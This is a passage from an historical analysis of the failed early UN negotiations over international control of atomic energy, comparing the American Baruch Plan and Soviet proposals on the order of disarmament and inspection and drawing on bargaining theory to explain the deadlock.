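Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, replied that bans alone had a poor record. Governments had outlawed poisoned wells and dum-dum bullets without success. Thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacterial weapons, yet all the major powers had continued their research and held large stocks before and during the war. He saw little reason to expect a ban on atomic weapons to work better.

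The 1925 protocol was also a poor precedent for Gromyko's treaty because it banned the use of gas but not its manufacture or storage, so a country could legally keep a stock to deter its enemies. Gromyko wanted to ban not only the use of atomic weapons but also their manufacture and storage, which are much harder for outsiders to see. But at the private meeting he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

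Gromyko made a stronger argument on 14 February 1947, in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He argued that working out a full system of control would take a long time even if the talks went well, so by refusing a ban until that system was ready, the Americans were in effect postponing the ban indefinitely. Governments had already lost eight months, he said. Meanwhile the United States was still making bombs, which he said it was using to put political pressure on other countries. He proposed concluding the ban at once and continuing to work on control afterwards.

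In June 1948 he added that governments had to decide what control was for before they set it up, because inspectors would have nothing to enforce if bombs were still legal. When critics said a country might secretly break the ban, he answered that the same was true of any treaty, and that governments signed treaties anyway.

Warren Austin, the American delegate to the Security Council, had answered the February speech by reading from the Commission's first report. Plants process nuclear fuel the same way for peaceful and military purposes until a very late stage. A government could therefore appear to obey a ban while building up what it needed for a bomb. The Commission's majority had concluded that a ban "standing alone" would fail and had to be part of a treaty that also set up inspection and safeguards.

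Gromyko and Austin both appealed to a disarmament resolution that the General Assembly had passed in December 1946. In it, the Assembly told the Security Council to "expedite" its work on the matter, as Gromyko wanted. But the Assembly also asked for conventions that would create a system of control and inspection, and it wanted those conventions "to include" the ban. This wording favours Austin on whether to separate the ban from control and inspection.

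Gromyko was right that the American plan set no date for ending the monopoly, but his own plan set no date for inspection. Once the United States had destroyed its bombs, it would have had much less to offer in return for access to Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union could have prolonged the talks on control as easily as the Americans could prolong the talks on the ban. He was also wrong to treat the risk of cheating as ordinary. A country that secretly kept a few bombs after everyone else gave theirs up could have threatened cities that had no way to retaliate.

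### Mines before bombs

Gromyko also complained that the American schedule would expose the Soviet Union first. He told the UN Security Council in June 1948 that the Baruch Plan contained a detailed programme for controlling raw materials but gave no timetable for inspecting the plants that made nuclear fuel. He asked whether raw materials were more dangerous than the atomic bomb, and argued that the plan would let American financiers take hold of other countries' uranium while the United States kept its freedom of action.

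Gromyko exaggerated when he claimed that the Americans wanted control to stop at the mines, because Baruch had also proposed putting the dangerous plants under the Authority. But there was no date for that step. By Gromyko's account, whenever he raised the question, the American delegates said the stages were a separate matter to settle later. The technical reasons for surveying ore first did not explain why the later steps had no timetable.

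In early 1947 the Soviet delegation had proposed that international inspectors enter all existing plants that produced nuclear fuel as soon as the relevant convention or conventions came into force. Nearly all of those plants were American. The first Soviet reactor had started up only on Christmas Eve 1946, as Goldschmidt notes, and the other delegations did not know about it. The Soviet proposal, like the American one, therefore favored its own side by starting inspection where the other country had more to reveal.

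Gromyko then accepted two changes that other delegations suggested. Governments would set up the control agency before inspection started, and inspectors would go to mines and plants at the same time. This was much fairer, because it would have opened Soviet mines and American plants together. He said the Americans still opposed it as untimely. Even with these changes, the proposal did not tie the destruction of the bombs to the progress of inspection.

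### Ownership and the hostile majority

The Soviet government objected to the Authority itself as well as to the timing. Gromyko described it as an international trust that American business would run as it pleased. His government would not allow foreigners to control any branch of the Soviet economy. In a March 1947 speech, reported by a New Zealand newspaper under the headline *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he said that international management would logically end with countries splitting the profits according to their shares.

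He also said that if the control agency could impose sanctions by simple majority, the American representatives would dictate the result. Given how votes usually went in the General Assembly and other UN bodies, he thought it unrealistic to expect the Soviet Union to agree to this.

Tsiang Tingfu, the Chinese delegate, replied that the agency would have the same rights and follow the same rules in every country. The majority was proposing only a "timid step" in limiting sovereignty, far short of the world government some scientists wanted. On the veto, Austin had argued that governments could set up enforceable safeguards under the UN Charter without relying solely on the Security Council. Gromyko thought this would undermine the Charter and imply from the outset that the great powers were likely to cheat.

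The voting record supports Gromyko's fear. Equal rules do not protect a country from biased decisions about how to apply them, and the Soviet Union was in the minority on the Commission. In December 1946 the Commission approved the main principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It reaffirmed them in September 1947 by ten to one, according to *Disarmament Negotiations*, a chronology that American officials later prepared for the President.

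Yet the majority withheld some powers that would have strengthened the Authority. After many sessions on whether the Authority should own uranium still in the ground, it decided that the ore would belong to the country where it lay. The Soviet government could also tolerate a hostile majority when the stakes were lower. Gromyko said in February 1947 that the control body could decide some matters by majority under its own rules. In June he proposed giving it the same member states as the Commission, where he usually had one ally. But he would not let that majority own or manage plants, or punish anybody.

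### The inspection offer of June 1947

On 11 June 1947 Gromyko at last described the control system he had in mind. An International Control Commission, within the framework of the Security Council, would have its own inspectors, recruited from many countries. They could enter any site that mined, produced or stored atomic materials, check the accounts, weigh and analyse the stocks, and demand explanations from governments. They could also carry out a special investigation if they suspected a violation of the ban. Countries could do unlimited peaceful atomic research, but could not use it for military purposes.

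This was a large change from July 1946, when Gromyko had played down inspection. Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in France the next day that the chance of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. He thought the plan would have had great influence if it had come a year earlier.

The visits would be periodic, however, because the Soviet delegation refused continuous inspection on the grounds that it would turn into "supervision and management". The American chronology describes the inspection rights as limited and subject to the Security Council veto. The veto would certainly have applied to punishment, since the inspectors could only recommend measures to the Council. It might not have applied to the inspections themselves if the control body made decisions as Gromyko had suggested in February.

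The Soviet position on the order of steps had changed less than its position on inspection. Gromyko's text called for control "simultaneously over all facilities", but this meant that mines and plants would come under control at the same time, not that control would start at the same time as the ban. When other delegates asked about the sequence, the Soviet representative insisted that the ban had to be in force before governments even concluded the convention on control.

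The Commission rejected the plan by nine votes to two on 5 April 1948. Experts from Britain, Canada, China and France, including Goldschmidt, had drafted the reasons:

- The plan would not prevent governments from diverting atomic material. The operators of a national plant could remove some of it between visits.
- It had no effective means of finding secret plants.
- It had no provision for prompt and effective enforcement.
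- It required countries to destroy their bombs before even this weak control existed.

The disagreement about secret plants was hard to resolve. The Soviet plan allowed special investigations only where there was already suspicion. The majority thought inspectors needed to search more widely, because otherwise they might never find grounds for suspicion. Gromyko ridiculed this as "gallivanting about the territory of a foreign State" without justification. The Soviet government relied on secrecy to protect its military sites from American bombers, so wide searches would have been a serious military disadvantage. But without them, a country could have avoided investigation by hiding a plant well enough.

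Goldschmidt later wondered whether he had helped destroy a unique opportunity. The Soviet Union had offered to open all its atomic sites, including its mines, and he came to think that the majority should at least have used the offer as a basis for discussion and bargained over when the United States would dismantle its bombs. He did not believe that either country would have renounced the bomb in 1948. He also saw that the offer might have been safe for Soviet leaders to make, because their demand for a prior ban made Western acceptance unlikely. The majority could have tested the offer by accepting the inspections if they began first, but it devoted only a few meetings to the plan.

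### From "ban first" to "both together"

In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet delegation at the General Assembly in Paris gave up its demand that the ban take effect first. It proposed two conventions, one on prohibition and one on control, which governments would sign and bring into force at the same time. According to the American chronology, the 1946 proposal remained the Soviet position "in essence" in the following years. This is fair about national ownership and the veto, but it omits the 1948 concession on sequencing.

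The concession was smaller in practice than it appeared. If the three-month deadline had stayed, the United States would still have destroyed its bombs long before inspectors could tell whether the Soviet Union was complying, even if both treaties had come into force on the same day. Simultaneous ratification would have solved the problem only if each step in destroying the bombs had waited for a matching step in inspection.

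The UN General Assembly instead endorsed the majority plan on 4 November 1948, by 40 votes to six. In the debate, one opponent said the resolution amounted to a declaration that the United States would keep its bombs intact and be free to use them.

By the next Assembly the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. John Hickerson gave the American answer on 23 November 1949, in the UN General Assembly's *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949). He said that under the majority plan nuclear fuel would leave American and Soviet weapons "at exactly the same moment". This promise would have meant little in 1946, when only the United States had atomic weapons, but by 1949 both countries would have had to give something up.

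Hickerson still rejected the Soviet proposals because they left dangerous materials in national hands. He argued that any system of inspection would then be no stronger than the good faith of the governments holding the materials. Andrei Vyshinsky, now the Soviet foreign minister, had recently told a committee that his country was using atomic explosives to blow up mountains. The Soviet Union had set off only its test bomb, but Hickerson replied that explosives that could move mountains could also destroy cities. He wanted an international agency to run the plants, with continuous inspection and the right to search for secret ones. He considered a weak treaty worse than none, because it would create a false sense of security and might give an aggressor a head start.

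Vladimír Clementis, the Czechoslovak foreign minister, answered that nobody could judge the Soviet system of control until the Commission had drafted a convention for it. He also complained that the majority was asking countries to surrender much of their sovereignty without committing to when or how the ban would take effect. This had been a fair criticism of the American plan since 1946, and Hickerson promised equal treatment but gave no date.

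The Soviet delegation changed its position again on 12 January 1952, proposing that the ban and strict international control begin simultaneously. It also accepted inspection on a continuing basis, which it had refused in 1947, but inspectors would have no right to interfere in a country's domestic affairs. The proposal did not make clear where inspection ended and interference began, so a government could have cited that proviso to keep inspectors out of a suspicious site.

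This met Hickerson's demand for continuous inspection but not his demand for international management of the plants. By then the Western governments also wanted a different order. In November 1951 the United States, Britain and France had proposed that countries disclose their armed forces and weapons, including atomic weapons, in progressive steps, with inspectors verifying the disclosures. In April 1952 the American delegation presented a version of this proposal to the new UN Disarmament Commission. The Soviet government had already rejected the three-power proposal and called for a convention banning atomic weapons.

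## The talks of 1946 and why they failed

The UN Atomic Energy Commission worked on the two plans for the second half of 1946 but spent hardly any time on the order of the steps. The chronology in its *Report to the Security Council* (1946) shows how the Commission stopped discussing that question.

A small group under Herbert Evatt, the Australian delegate, met five times between 1 and 11 July. Evatt then listed three disagreements that governments would have to settle before anyone could write a plan: whether to ban atomic weapons in a separate treaty or within a general system of control, what kinds of control to have, and how the controls would relate to the United Nations. The first of these was the quarrel between Baruch and Gromyko over what should come first. The list did not cover when the United States would stop making bombs or get rid of the ones it had.

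The delegates argued over the plans for the rest of July and then put the political questions aside. On 31 July they asked a committee of scientists, one from each country, whether effective control was possible. The scientists met almost daily in August. They found nothing in the available facts to suggest that control was technically impossible, and they declined to say whether it was politically possible. All twelve accepted the report on 26 September, although the Soviet member added that the committee had so little information that most of its conclusions were only hypothetical.

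On 8 October the delegates, including the Soviet delegation, voted unanimously to work out safeguards for "each stage in the production and use of atomic energy". These were physical stages, such as mines, refineries, separation plants and reactors. The delegates discussed them about twice a week and had a draft by 13 December, but this work did not settle whether inspectors would enter the first mine before or after the United States dismantled its first bomb.

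The American delegation had expected to discuss the timetable much sooner. In August, according to the Department of State's notes, Baruch's associate John Hancock told military officers that specific proposals on stages might be needed within three or four weeks. At the end of December, the Commission said it had still considered the transition to full control "only in broad outline". Gromyko's later complaint that the Americans kept postponing the subject was therefore fair. The two governments argued publicly about who should go first but never negotiated a schedule.

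### Wallace's letter and Baruch's answer

Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought the lack of a schedule was the most important problem in the talks. Truman had asked his cabinet for their views on foreign policy, and Wallace sent him a long letter on 23 July. In a diary note held by the Truman Library (1946), Truman recalled telling his staff that Wallace had sent him "a great political document". Truman passed the letter on to Byrnes.

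Wallace (1946), in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, asked how American actions since the war must look from abroad. He listed $13 billion for the armed forces, the atomic tests at Bikini, the continued production of bombs, and the effort to secure air bases across half the globe. He asked Truman to imagine that the Soviet Union had the bomb, long-range bombers and bases within a thousand miles of the American coast, and that the United States had none of these.

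In a passage that Zaidi and Dafoe quote, Wallace compared the United States and the Soviet Union in the atomic talks to card players. The Soviet Union's only two cards were that the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had much stronger cards in its stock of bombs, working plants, bombers and bases. Yet it was in effect asking the Soviet government to show both its cards immediately, and telling it that "after we have seen her cards we will decide" whether to go on with the game. Wallace wanted a treaty with a "definite sequence of events" instead, and warned that the talks were otherwise heading for deadlock.

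This describes a rival-first order well, although walking away after ratification would have broken the treaty. According to *Wallace Again*, a September 1946 report in New Zealand's Greymouth Evening Star, Wallace also favoured seeking agreement even though the Soviet government might prefer to stall until it had caught up. Many of his colleagues would not accept that risk.

The Commerce Department released the letter in September because it was about to leak. Baruch, upset, telephoned Eleanor Roosevelt, the late president's widow, to say that Wallace's statements about the bomb had no basis in fact and that Wallace should admit he had been misinformed. The editorial commentary in *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* (1946) describes what followed. The two men met, but Wallace did not think he had made any mistakes. In early October Baruch told reporters that Wallace's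 account of the plan was either "misinformation or complete distortion". Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance had created the impasse.

By then Wallace had lost his job. Byrnes, who was negotiating in Paris, had asked Truman to choose between Wallace's policy and his own, and Truman demanded Wallace's resignation on 20 September. Truman dismissed him more over general policy towards the Soviet Union than over the stages of the atomic plan. But the dismissal removed a cabinet member who wanted a fixed sequence, and it would have given Soviet officials little reason to expect one.

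At the August meeting Hancock, one of Baruch's associates, said that the American delegation had "no intention whatever" of compromising the basic principles of its plan. He considered those principles the minimum for a workable system and would accommodate other delegations only on details that the Americans had not yet worked out. The timetable was one of those details, so in theory it was negotiable.

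### The Soviet cables

The Soviet government was also reconsidering its position on inspection, though not on the order of the steps. The evidence is in cables from Stalin's files, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project. He complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. But he was not enthusiastic about the American plan. Zaidi and Dafoe quote his view, from the same year, that any international control organisation would "in reality" probably be American.

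Stalin told an American journalist on 28 October that strict international control was necessary. The next day, Molotov proposed to the General Assembly a general reduction of armaments, with a ban on atomic weapons as the most important task. He attacked the Baruch Plan as a way of keeping the American monopoly, and warned that if one side had atomic bombs, the other might find atomic bombs too, "and perhaps something else". American officials had expected a milder speech after his conciliatory remarks on arriving in New York. The Ashburton Guardian's *United States' Stand* (1946) reports that Baruch said that week that the United States would sign no agreement that included a veto, and that disarming alone would be "suicide".

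Molotov's proposal did not mention international control, and the Americans said so. On 7 November he cabled Stalin to suggest adding a call for permanent control through special inspection bodies set up within the Security Council system. Stalin approved on 9 November. His only comment was that inspectors for atomic energy should be separate from inspectors for other arms, because atomic inspection would be permanent and inspection of other arms temporary.

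The exchange shows that Soviet leaders could change their position when they were losing an argument and that Stalin paid attention to the details, but not that he wanted inspectors in the Soviet Union. Holloway warns that the care Stalin and Molotov took over these proposals does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its atomic monopoly, and a coherent alternative helped him do that.

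The new point did not change the order. In the cables that Holloway describes, neither man suggests letting inspection begin before the ban. A November 1948 draft directive for the Soviet delegation still treated proposed production quotas as useless without a ban on atomic weapons. The demand for a ban was therefore more than a public debating point, since Soviet officials also gave it to one another as an instruction.

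### The votes of December

In early December the American delegation submitted a draft resolution on arms reduction to the Assembly. Molotov thought it could serve as a basis, and Stalin agreed on condition that Molotov insist on certain changes. Molotov mainly wanted the Security Council to speed up its work on keeping atomic weapons out of national forces. The Assembly passed the amended text unanimously on 14 December.

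Both governments got something from the Assembly's resolution. The control system would operate "within the framework of the Security Council", as the Soviet government wanted, but the bodies running it would take their powers from their own treaty, which would include the ban, as the American government wanted. The Assembly also asked for assurance that arms reductions would be observed by all participants and "not unilaterally by only some". This request fits badly with a plan under which only one country had atomic weapons to destroy. But the members did not specify which step would come first, which is probably one reason they could all vote for the resolution.

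Baruch was meanwhile pressing for a vote in the Commission. In November its members had decided to report to the Security Council by 31 December, because some would lose their seats at the end of the year. On 5 December Baruch presented findings and recommendations for the report. They included a step-by-step transition and gave the Commission the power to decide when each stage was complete. Gromyko cabled the text to Moscow on 16 December (Gromyko, 1946, *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*).

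This was a small concession. Some American officers had wanted in August to give that power to a body in which the United States had a veto, but the United States could usually count on a majority in the Commission anyway. The text still had no dates and did not say at which stage the bombs would be disposed of.

Gromyko stopped taking part in the debate on 17 December, saying he needed more time to study the proposals. The Commission approved the principles of the proposals three days later. A working committee then turned them into a draft report and agreed on everything except the veto.

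The final vote took place in the Atomic Energy Commission on 30 December 1946. Later accounts disagree about it, and Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening that the Commission had approved the report by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss's eyewitness report for the New York Herald Tribune, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946), gives the same result and puts the vote at 3:27 in the afternoon. Some of the confusion may arise because the Commission had voted on only the principles on 20 December and the report is dated 31 December.

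The Commission made its decisions by majority, so the two abstentions did not block anything there. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, and a treaty would have been of little use without Soviet ratification. The Council was still discussing the report on 25 February 1947 (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Twelfth Meeting*, 1947), and in March it asked the Commission for another one.

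Gromyko explained his objections before the vote. The Australian summary lists three: the report did not place control firmly within the Security Council, its passages on the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and a decision to ban atomic weapons should have been the first step. He asked the Commission to go through Baruch's proposals item by item and to start at once on a treaty banning the weapons. The Australian delegate answered that this would throw away six months of work and put the talks back where they had been at the end of June.

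The complaint about throwing away progress was reasonable for the technical work, but the negotiators had made no progress on the order of the steps.

Baruch resigned a few days later. Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". It was due at least as much to the number of countries on the Commission that were friendly to the United States. The Soviet Union, the only other country that could have made the plan work, had not voted for it.

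### Was the order of the steps to blame?

Kihss, who watched the final session, thought the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. The delegates never got as far as exchanging proposed schedules, which suggests that the order of the steps was not the main obstacle.

But the order of steps could have hurt the talks earlier, by making each plan unacceptable from the start. The first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan in the Soviet press was about stages. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the *Pravda* writer asked why the United States would be free to go on making bombs through most of the process. No American official in the August meeting suggested giving up the bombs early. Each government may have seen little point in bargaining when the other's opening position was so far from its own.

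The silence about schedules therefore does not settle why the talks failed. A better test is whether they would have succeeded with a fairer schedule, which depends on what other obstacles they faced.

### Stalin's bomb

Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. One historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe estimates that it cost more than the American project, an enormous sum for a country devastated by the war. Zaidi and Dafoe argue, drawing on Holloway, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, and other historians, that Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He does not seem to have greatly feared atomic bombs or an arms race. He thought he could catch up, or make up the difference with his army.

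The continuing Soviet bomb programme does not prove this on its own, because the United States also went on making bombs during the talks, and any government that expects negotiations to fail will prepare for failure. Gromyko gave more direct evidence forty years later, when he recalled being certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. Gromyko had been Stalin's negotiator and knew him well, but by then he was an old man explaining a policy that he had defended in public.

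He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Stalin's determination may have depended partly on what he expected the Americans to do. If so, an earlier American concession might have mattered. But nothing in the published cables suggests that Stalin considered stopping in return for one, and by the end of 1946 his scientists had a working reactor.

Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, which is the most serious objection to blaming the failure of the talks on the order of the steps. If so, a plan that bound the United States first would have left it without bombs while he built his, and a plan that bound both sides at the same pace would have broken down as soon as inspectors looked for his plants.

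### The veto

Baruch devoted much of his effort to removing the veto over sanctions, and several Americans thought he was wasting it. Wallace argued that the veto would be meaningless once governments had ratified a treaty, because if one of them broke it, the others could respond as they chose, including by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar criticisms. Zaidi and Dafoe, following the historian Gregg Herken, suggest that Baruch had praised the removal of the veto so highly to the American public that he could no longer back down.

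The dispute over the veto harmed the talks. It let Gromyko defend the UN Charter, which was easier than defending a ban without inspection. At the end of December the working committee could not even agree on the phrase "by veto or otherwise". The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto passages, to show how much the members agreed on apart from the veto, but decided not to press it.

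The Soviet side made some concessions. On 30 December Gromyko accepted, as Molotov already had in the Assembly, that inspectors could work under their own rules, with majority decisions "in appropriate cases". But Gromyko would not accept majority decisions on punishment.

If Wallace was right, the United States would have given up very little by dropping the veto clause. The year might have ended on friendlier terms, but probably still without a treaty, because the Soviet government also wanted the ban to come first, and in 1947 it rejected international ownership of the plants.

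### Inspectors in a closed country

Stalin disliked having foreign missions of any kind in the Soviet Union. International inspectors would have travelled to mines and plants, seen how badly the war had damaged the country, and met people who had little contact with foreigners. They might also have identified targets for American bombers. The fear of attack had some basis. Wallace told Truman in July that some military thinkers favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had atomic bombs, an idea he called immoral and stupid.

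Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine an inspection scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state. The Soviet offers of inspection in November 1946 and June 1947 count against the strongest version of this claim, but neither offer would have let inspectors search the country freely for secret plants.

The Americans also wanted to hide from other governments how few bombs they had and that they were trying to buy up the world's best uranium ore. Admiral Turner told the August meeting that the United States should be willing to open all its industrial plants if other countries did the same, which was easier for an open country to say than for a closed one. He expected the main difficulty to be trade secrets.

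The order of the steps made the problem worse. Under the American plan, inspectors would have mapped Soviet atomic sites while the United States still had atomic bombs to drop on them, which was when such a map was most dangerous to the Soviet Union. If the United States had given up some of its bombs first, the map would have been a little less frightening, but Stalin would still have had to worry about ordinary bombers and the effect of foreign inspectors on a police state.

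### American reluctance

Many American officials did not want to give up the bomb at all, because they counted on it to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Groves believed the United States could safely give it up only once war itself was outlawed and the ban could be enforced, and he did not expect to see that.

American officials also underestimated the Soviet bomb project. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a widespread belief that Soviet industry was too backward to produce a bomb soon. Groves thought Soviet uranium was so low-grade that using it quickly would take a revolution in extraction methods. People in Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Anyone who believed this had little reason to hurry, and a slow schedule that put American concessions last would have seemed safe.

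Zaidi and Dafoe go further and conclude that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up hope and was negotiating only for propaganda. The notes of the August meeting partly support this. Groves wanted the delegation to look fair and patient, whether or not the Soviets were likely to accept, so that the world and American scientists would back the United States if the talks failed. Hancock worried that Americans might turn against making more bombs, and Groves favoured discouraging such a debate in private.

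Yet the same people spent much of the afternoon on where to put plants, who would certify each stage and what to do about countries that cheated, which suggests they were not interested only in appearances. They probably would have welcomed a treaty on their own terms but did not expect to get one. They had no other plan ready, and Ferdinand Eberstadt feared that even discussing one would make people suspect that the first proposal had been designed to fail.

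### Quarrels elsewhere

The talks also came at a bad time. The two governments had been arguing since 1945 about Poland, Romania and Germany. In February and March 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past an agreed deadline, and Winston Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. Truman's decision to cancel wartime aid may also have strengthened Soviet officials who preferred to act alone.

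In *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, Chace (1996) blames much of the failure on these tensions. He argues that the confrontational atmosphere undid Acheson's proposal, and that there might have been no Cold War if Acheson had succeeded. The second claim is nearly true by definition, since a Soviet Union that let an international body run its atomic plants would have been a very different country. The first is more useful, but it overlooks how the bomb and the talks added to the tensions. Stimson had warned in September 1945 that the bomb itself would dominate relations with Moscow, and the dispute over who should disarm first gave each government another reason to distrust the other.

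### What historians conclude

Historians differ more in emphasis than in verdict. Herken stresses how much American officials expected to gain from the atomic monopoly while it lasted. Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government would take the risks that the other required for an agreement. Holloway puts more weight on Stalin's commitment to a Soviet bomb. Craig and Radchenko doubt that the Soviet government expected anyone to accept its own plan, which they see mainly as propaganda and perhaps as a way to learn about the American project.

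Zaidi and Dafoe combine these explanations and call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one cause would probably not have saved the talks. Clearer thinking and better-informed officials would not have been enough either. They can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one in which the Soviet Union accepted a junior role or had fewer conflicts with the United States in Europe and Asia.

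Another of their conditions is rough equality between the two countries in both atomic and conventional forces, which they write would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. This suggests that the question of who went first was hard to answer because the two countries started from unequal positions, and that a cleverer timetable could have helped only so much.

The verdict is persuasive, but it rests on only one set of talks, and historians know far more about the American side than the Soviet side. When several causes are each strong enough to produce a failure, historians cannot tell from the failure how strong each one was. The order of the steps might have been enough to sink an agreement even between two governments that sincerely wanted one, but the 1946 talks did not test that.

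### If Stimson had gone to Moscow

Stimson's proposal of September 1945 would have avoided several of the later difficulties. The United States would have approached the Soviet Union directly, before the spy scandal and the crisis over Iran, and without a public debate in which both governments spoke to impress an audience. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would have stopped work on bombs together. According to a document in the State Department's atomic energy files, Stimson was not suggesting that the United States reveal how it made its bombs.

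Other cabinet members opposed sharing even information that was less sensitive. Clinton Anderson, the secretary of agriculture, doubted that the Soviet Union could build a bomb, believed that Americans had a unique genius for technology, and saw no duty to share secrets even with allies, according to an archive's summary of his letter to Truman in *Pages 10-14 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). The attorney general also opposed sharing information with the Soviet Union and wanted Congress to take up the matter, according to *Pages 56-57 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023).

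On 8 October 1945 Truman announced that the United States would not give other countries its methods of making bombs. The next day TASS, the Soviet news agency, sent home a digest of the American press, which quoted a Washington newspaper's prediction that the Russians would now work on a bomb "with redoubled energy". But the Soviet crash programme had begun in August, so Truman's statement can hardly have caused it.

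The main weakness of Stimson's idea is that stopping together would not have left the two countries equal. The United States would have kept its finished bombs and the people who knew how to make more, while the Soviet Union would have had neither. Stalin would have had to accept this indefinitely in return for a promise that nobody would use the American bombs without his consent. Stimson had also proposed no inspection, so the Americans might not have noticed if Stalin had agreed and then cheated. Many American officials did not think it worth building a system to detect a Soviet test.

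The Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis argues that Truman weakened his bargaining position by committing the United States to international control in late 1945 without getting anything in return. An offer to Moscow that September would have been open to the same criticism, although Stimson's version at least asked for a matching promise.

The approach was still worth trying. It would have required the United States to pause its bomb programme while no other country had a bomb, and a flat Soviet refusal would have been informative. It might also have made the 1946 talks less bitter. But it probably would not have stopped the Soviet project, since it would have kept the Soviet Union permanently behind the United States and given Stalin an easy way to cheat.

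### If the United States had stopped making bombs

A production halt in the summer of 1946 would have been a smaller step and would have answered the complaint in *Pravda*. Wallace had also named continued production as one reason the American offer looked insincere. But in October Tolman advised Hancock against a halt, partly because the Soviets could claim it was a sham.

To answer that charge, the delegation could have offered to let the Commission's scientists visit Oak Ridge and count what left the plant, if they could also visit a Soviet site. The offer would have tested Skobeltsyn's worry about how his government's position looked. A refusal would have embarrassed Gromyko more than any speech about the veto. If the Soviets had accepted, both countries would have gained a little experience with inspection before either gave up anything vital. But the visitors would have learned something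 about how the plant worked, when the Soviet project was having trouble separating uranium on a large scale in 1946.

Domestic politics also made a halt difficult. Senators Vandenberg and Connally insisted on stages, and a halt before any treaty would have looked like completing the first stage for nothing in exchange. Hancock feared a public campaign against the bomb, which suggests that the delegation would have expected a halt to encourage its critics at home.

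Even a halt that everyone believed in would have left the United States with its existing bombs. Gromyko was asking the United States to destroy them, and his own government was a few days from starting its first reactor when the Commission began its last round of meetings in December. A halt could have strengthened the American case and made the Soviet one harder to defend, but it is hard to see how it could have persuaded Stalin to shut the reactor down.

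## Why neither side would go first

Even if Stalin had wanted a treaty, the American plan would have required him to stop his bomb project, show foreigners his uranium mines, and wait years for the United States to dispose of its bombs. By the time the Americans' turn came, he would have given them most of what they wanted and had little left to withhold. The Soviet plan would have put Truman in much the same position, with his bombs gone and the Soviet Union still closed to inspectors.

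### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The standard account comes from "Rationalist Explanations for War," in which Fearon (1995) asked why governments ever fight when war destroys things they could have divided peacefully. One of his answers is that they misjudge each other, because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has reasons to bluff. The other is that two governments may understand each other's motives perfectly and still turn down a bargain that both prefer to fighting, because one of them would later gain by breaking it and nobody could stop it.

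Fearon's simplest example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. A good sheriff could hold them to a truce. Without one, neither can rely on the other's promise, however long they expect to be neighbours. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate because each can retaliate if betrayed, but here the betrayal would kill the person who would retaliate.

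Baruch tried to make international control of atomic energy enforceable by demanding punishments that no country could veto, but a great power would have had little to fear from any penalty short of war.

Fearon also looks at bargains over things that are themselves sources of strength. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more, and the Winter War followed. In 1946 Stalin faced a similar request himself. A survey of Soviet uranium would have done him little harm in itself, but it would have strengthened the Americans in every later argument about what he had to do next.

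This kind of distrust does not go away when governments know each other better. A sincere American delegation could not have promised what a later president would do once Soviet mines were under international control and American bombs were still in storage. There was also plenty of ordinary suspicion in 1946, and Fearon accepts that uncertainty about motives can make a commitment problem worse.

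### Inspection that reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments seldom agree to limit weapons because inspectors checking for cheating also learn things that would be useful in a war. They argue that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why these agreements are rare, since with enough inspection governments would not need to trust each other.

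In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Inspection must be thorough enough that the first state would expect to be caught before cheating paid off, which they call the transparency requirement. But inspection must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit the information, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than to keep the agreement. They call this the security requirement. No agreement is possible if the minimum inspection needed for transparency exceeds the maximum that security allows.

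Atomic energy in 1946 required a lot of inspection, and the Soviet Union had reason to accept little. The minimum inspection needed is high when a weapon would change the balance of power quickly, or when the work looks civilian. Plants made nuclear fuel for power and for bombs in almost the same way, and Groves thought parts of the process would be easy to hide in a large factory. The maximum inspection a country will accept is low when the country is secretive and its other secrets are close to what is being inspected. Inspectors looking for hidden Soviet plants would have had to travel through a closed country that was afraid of American bombers.

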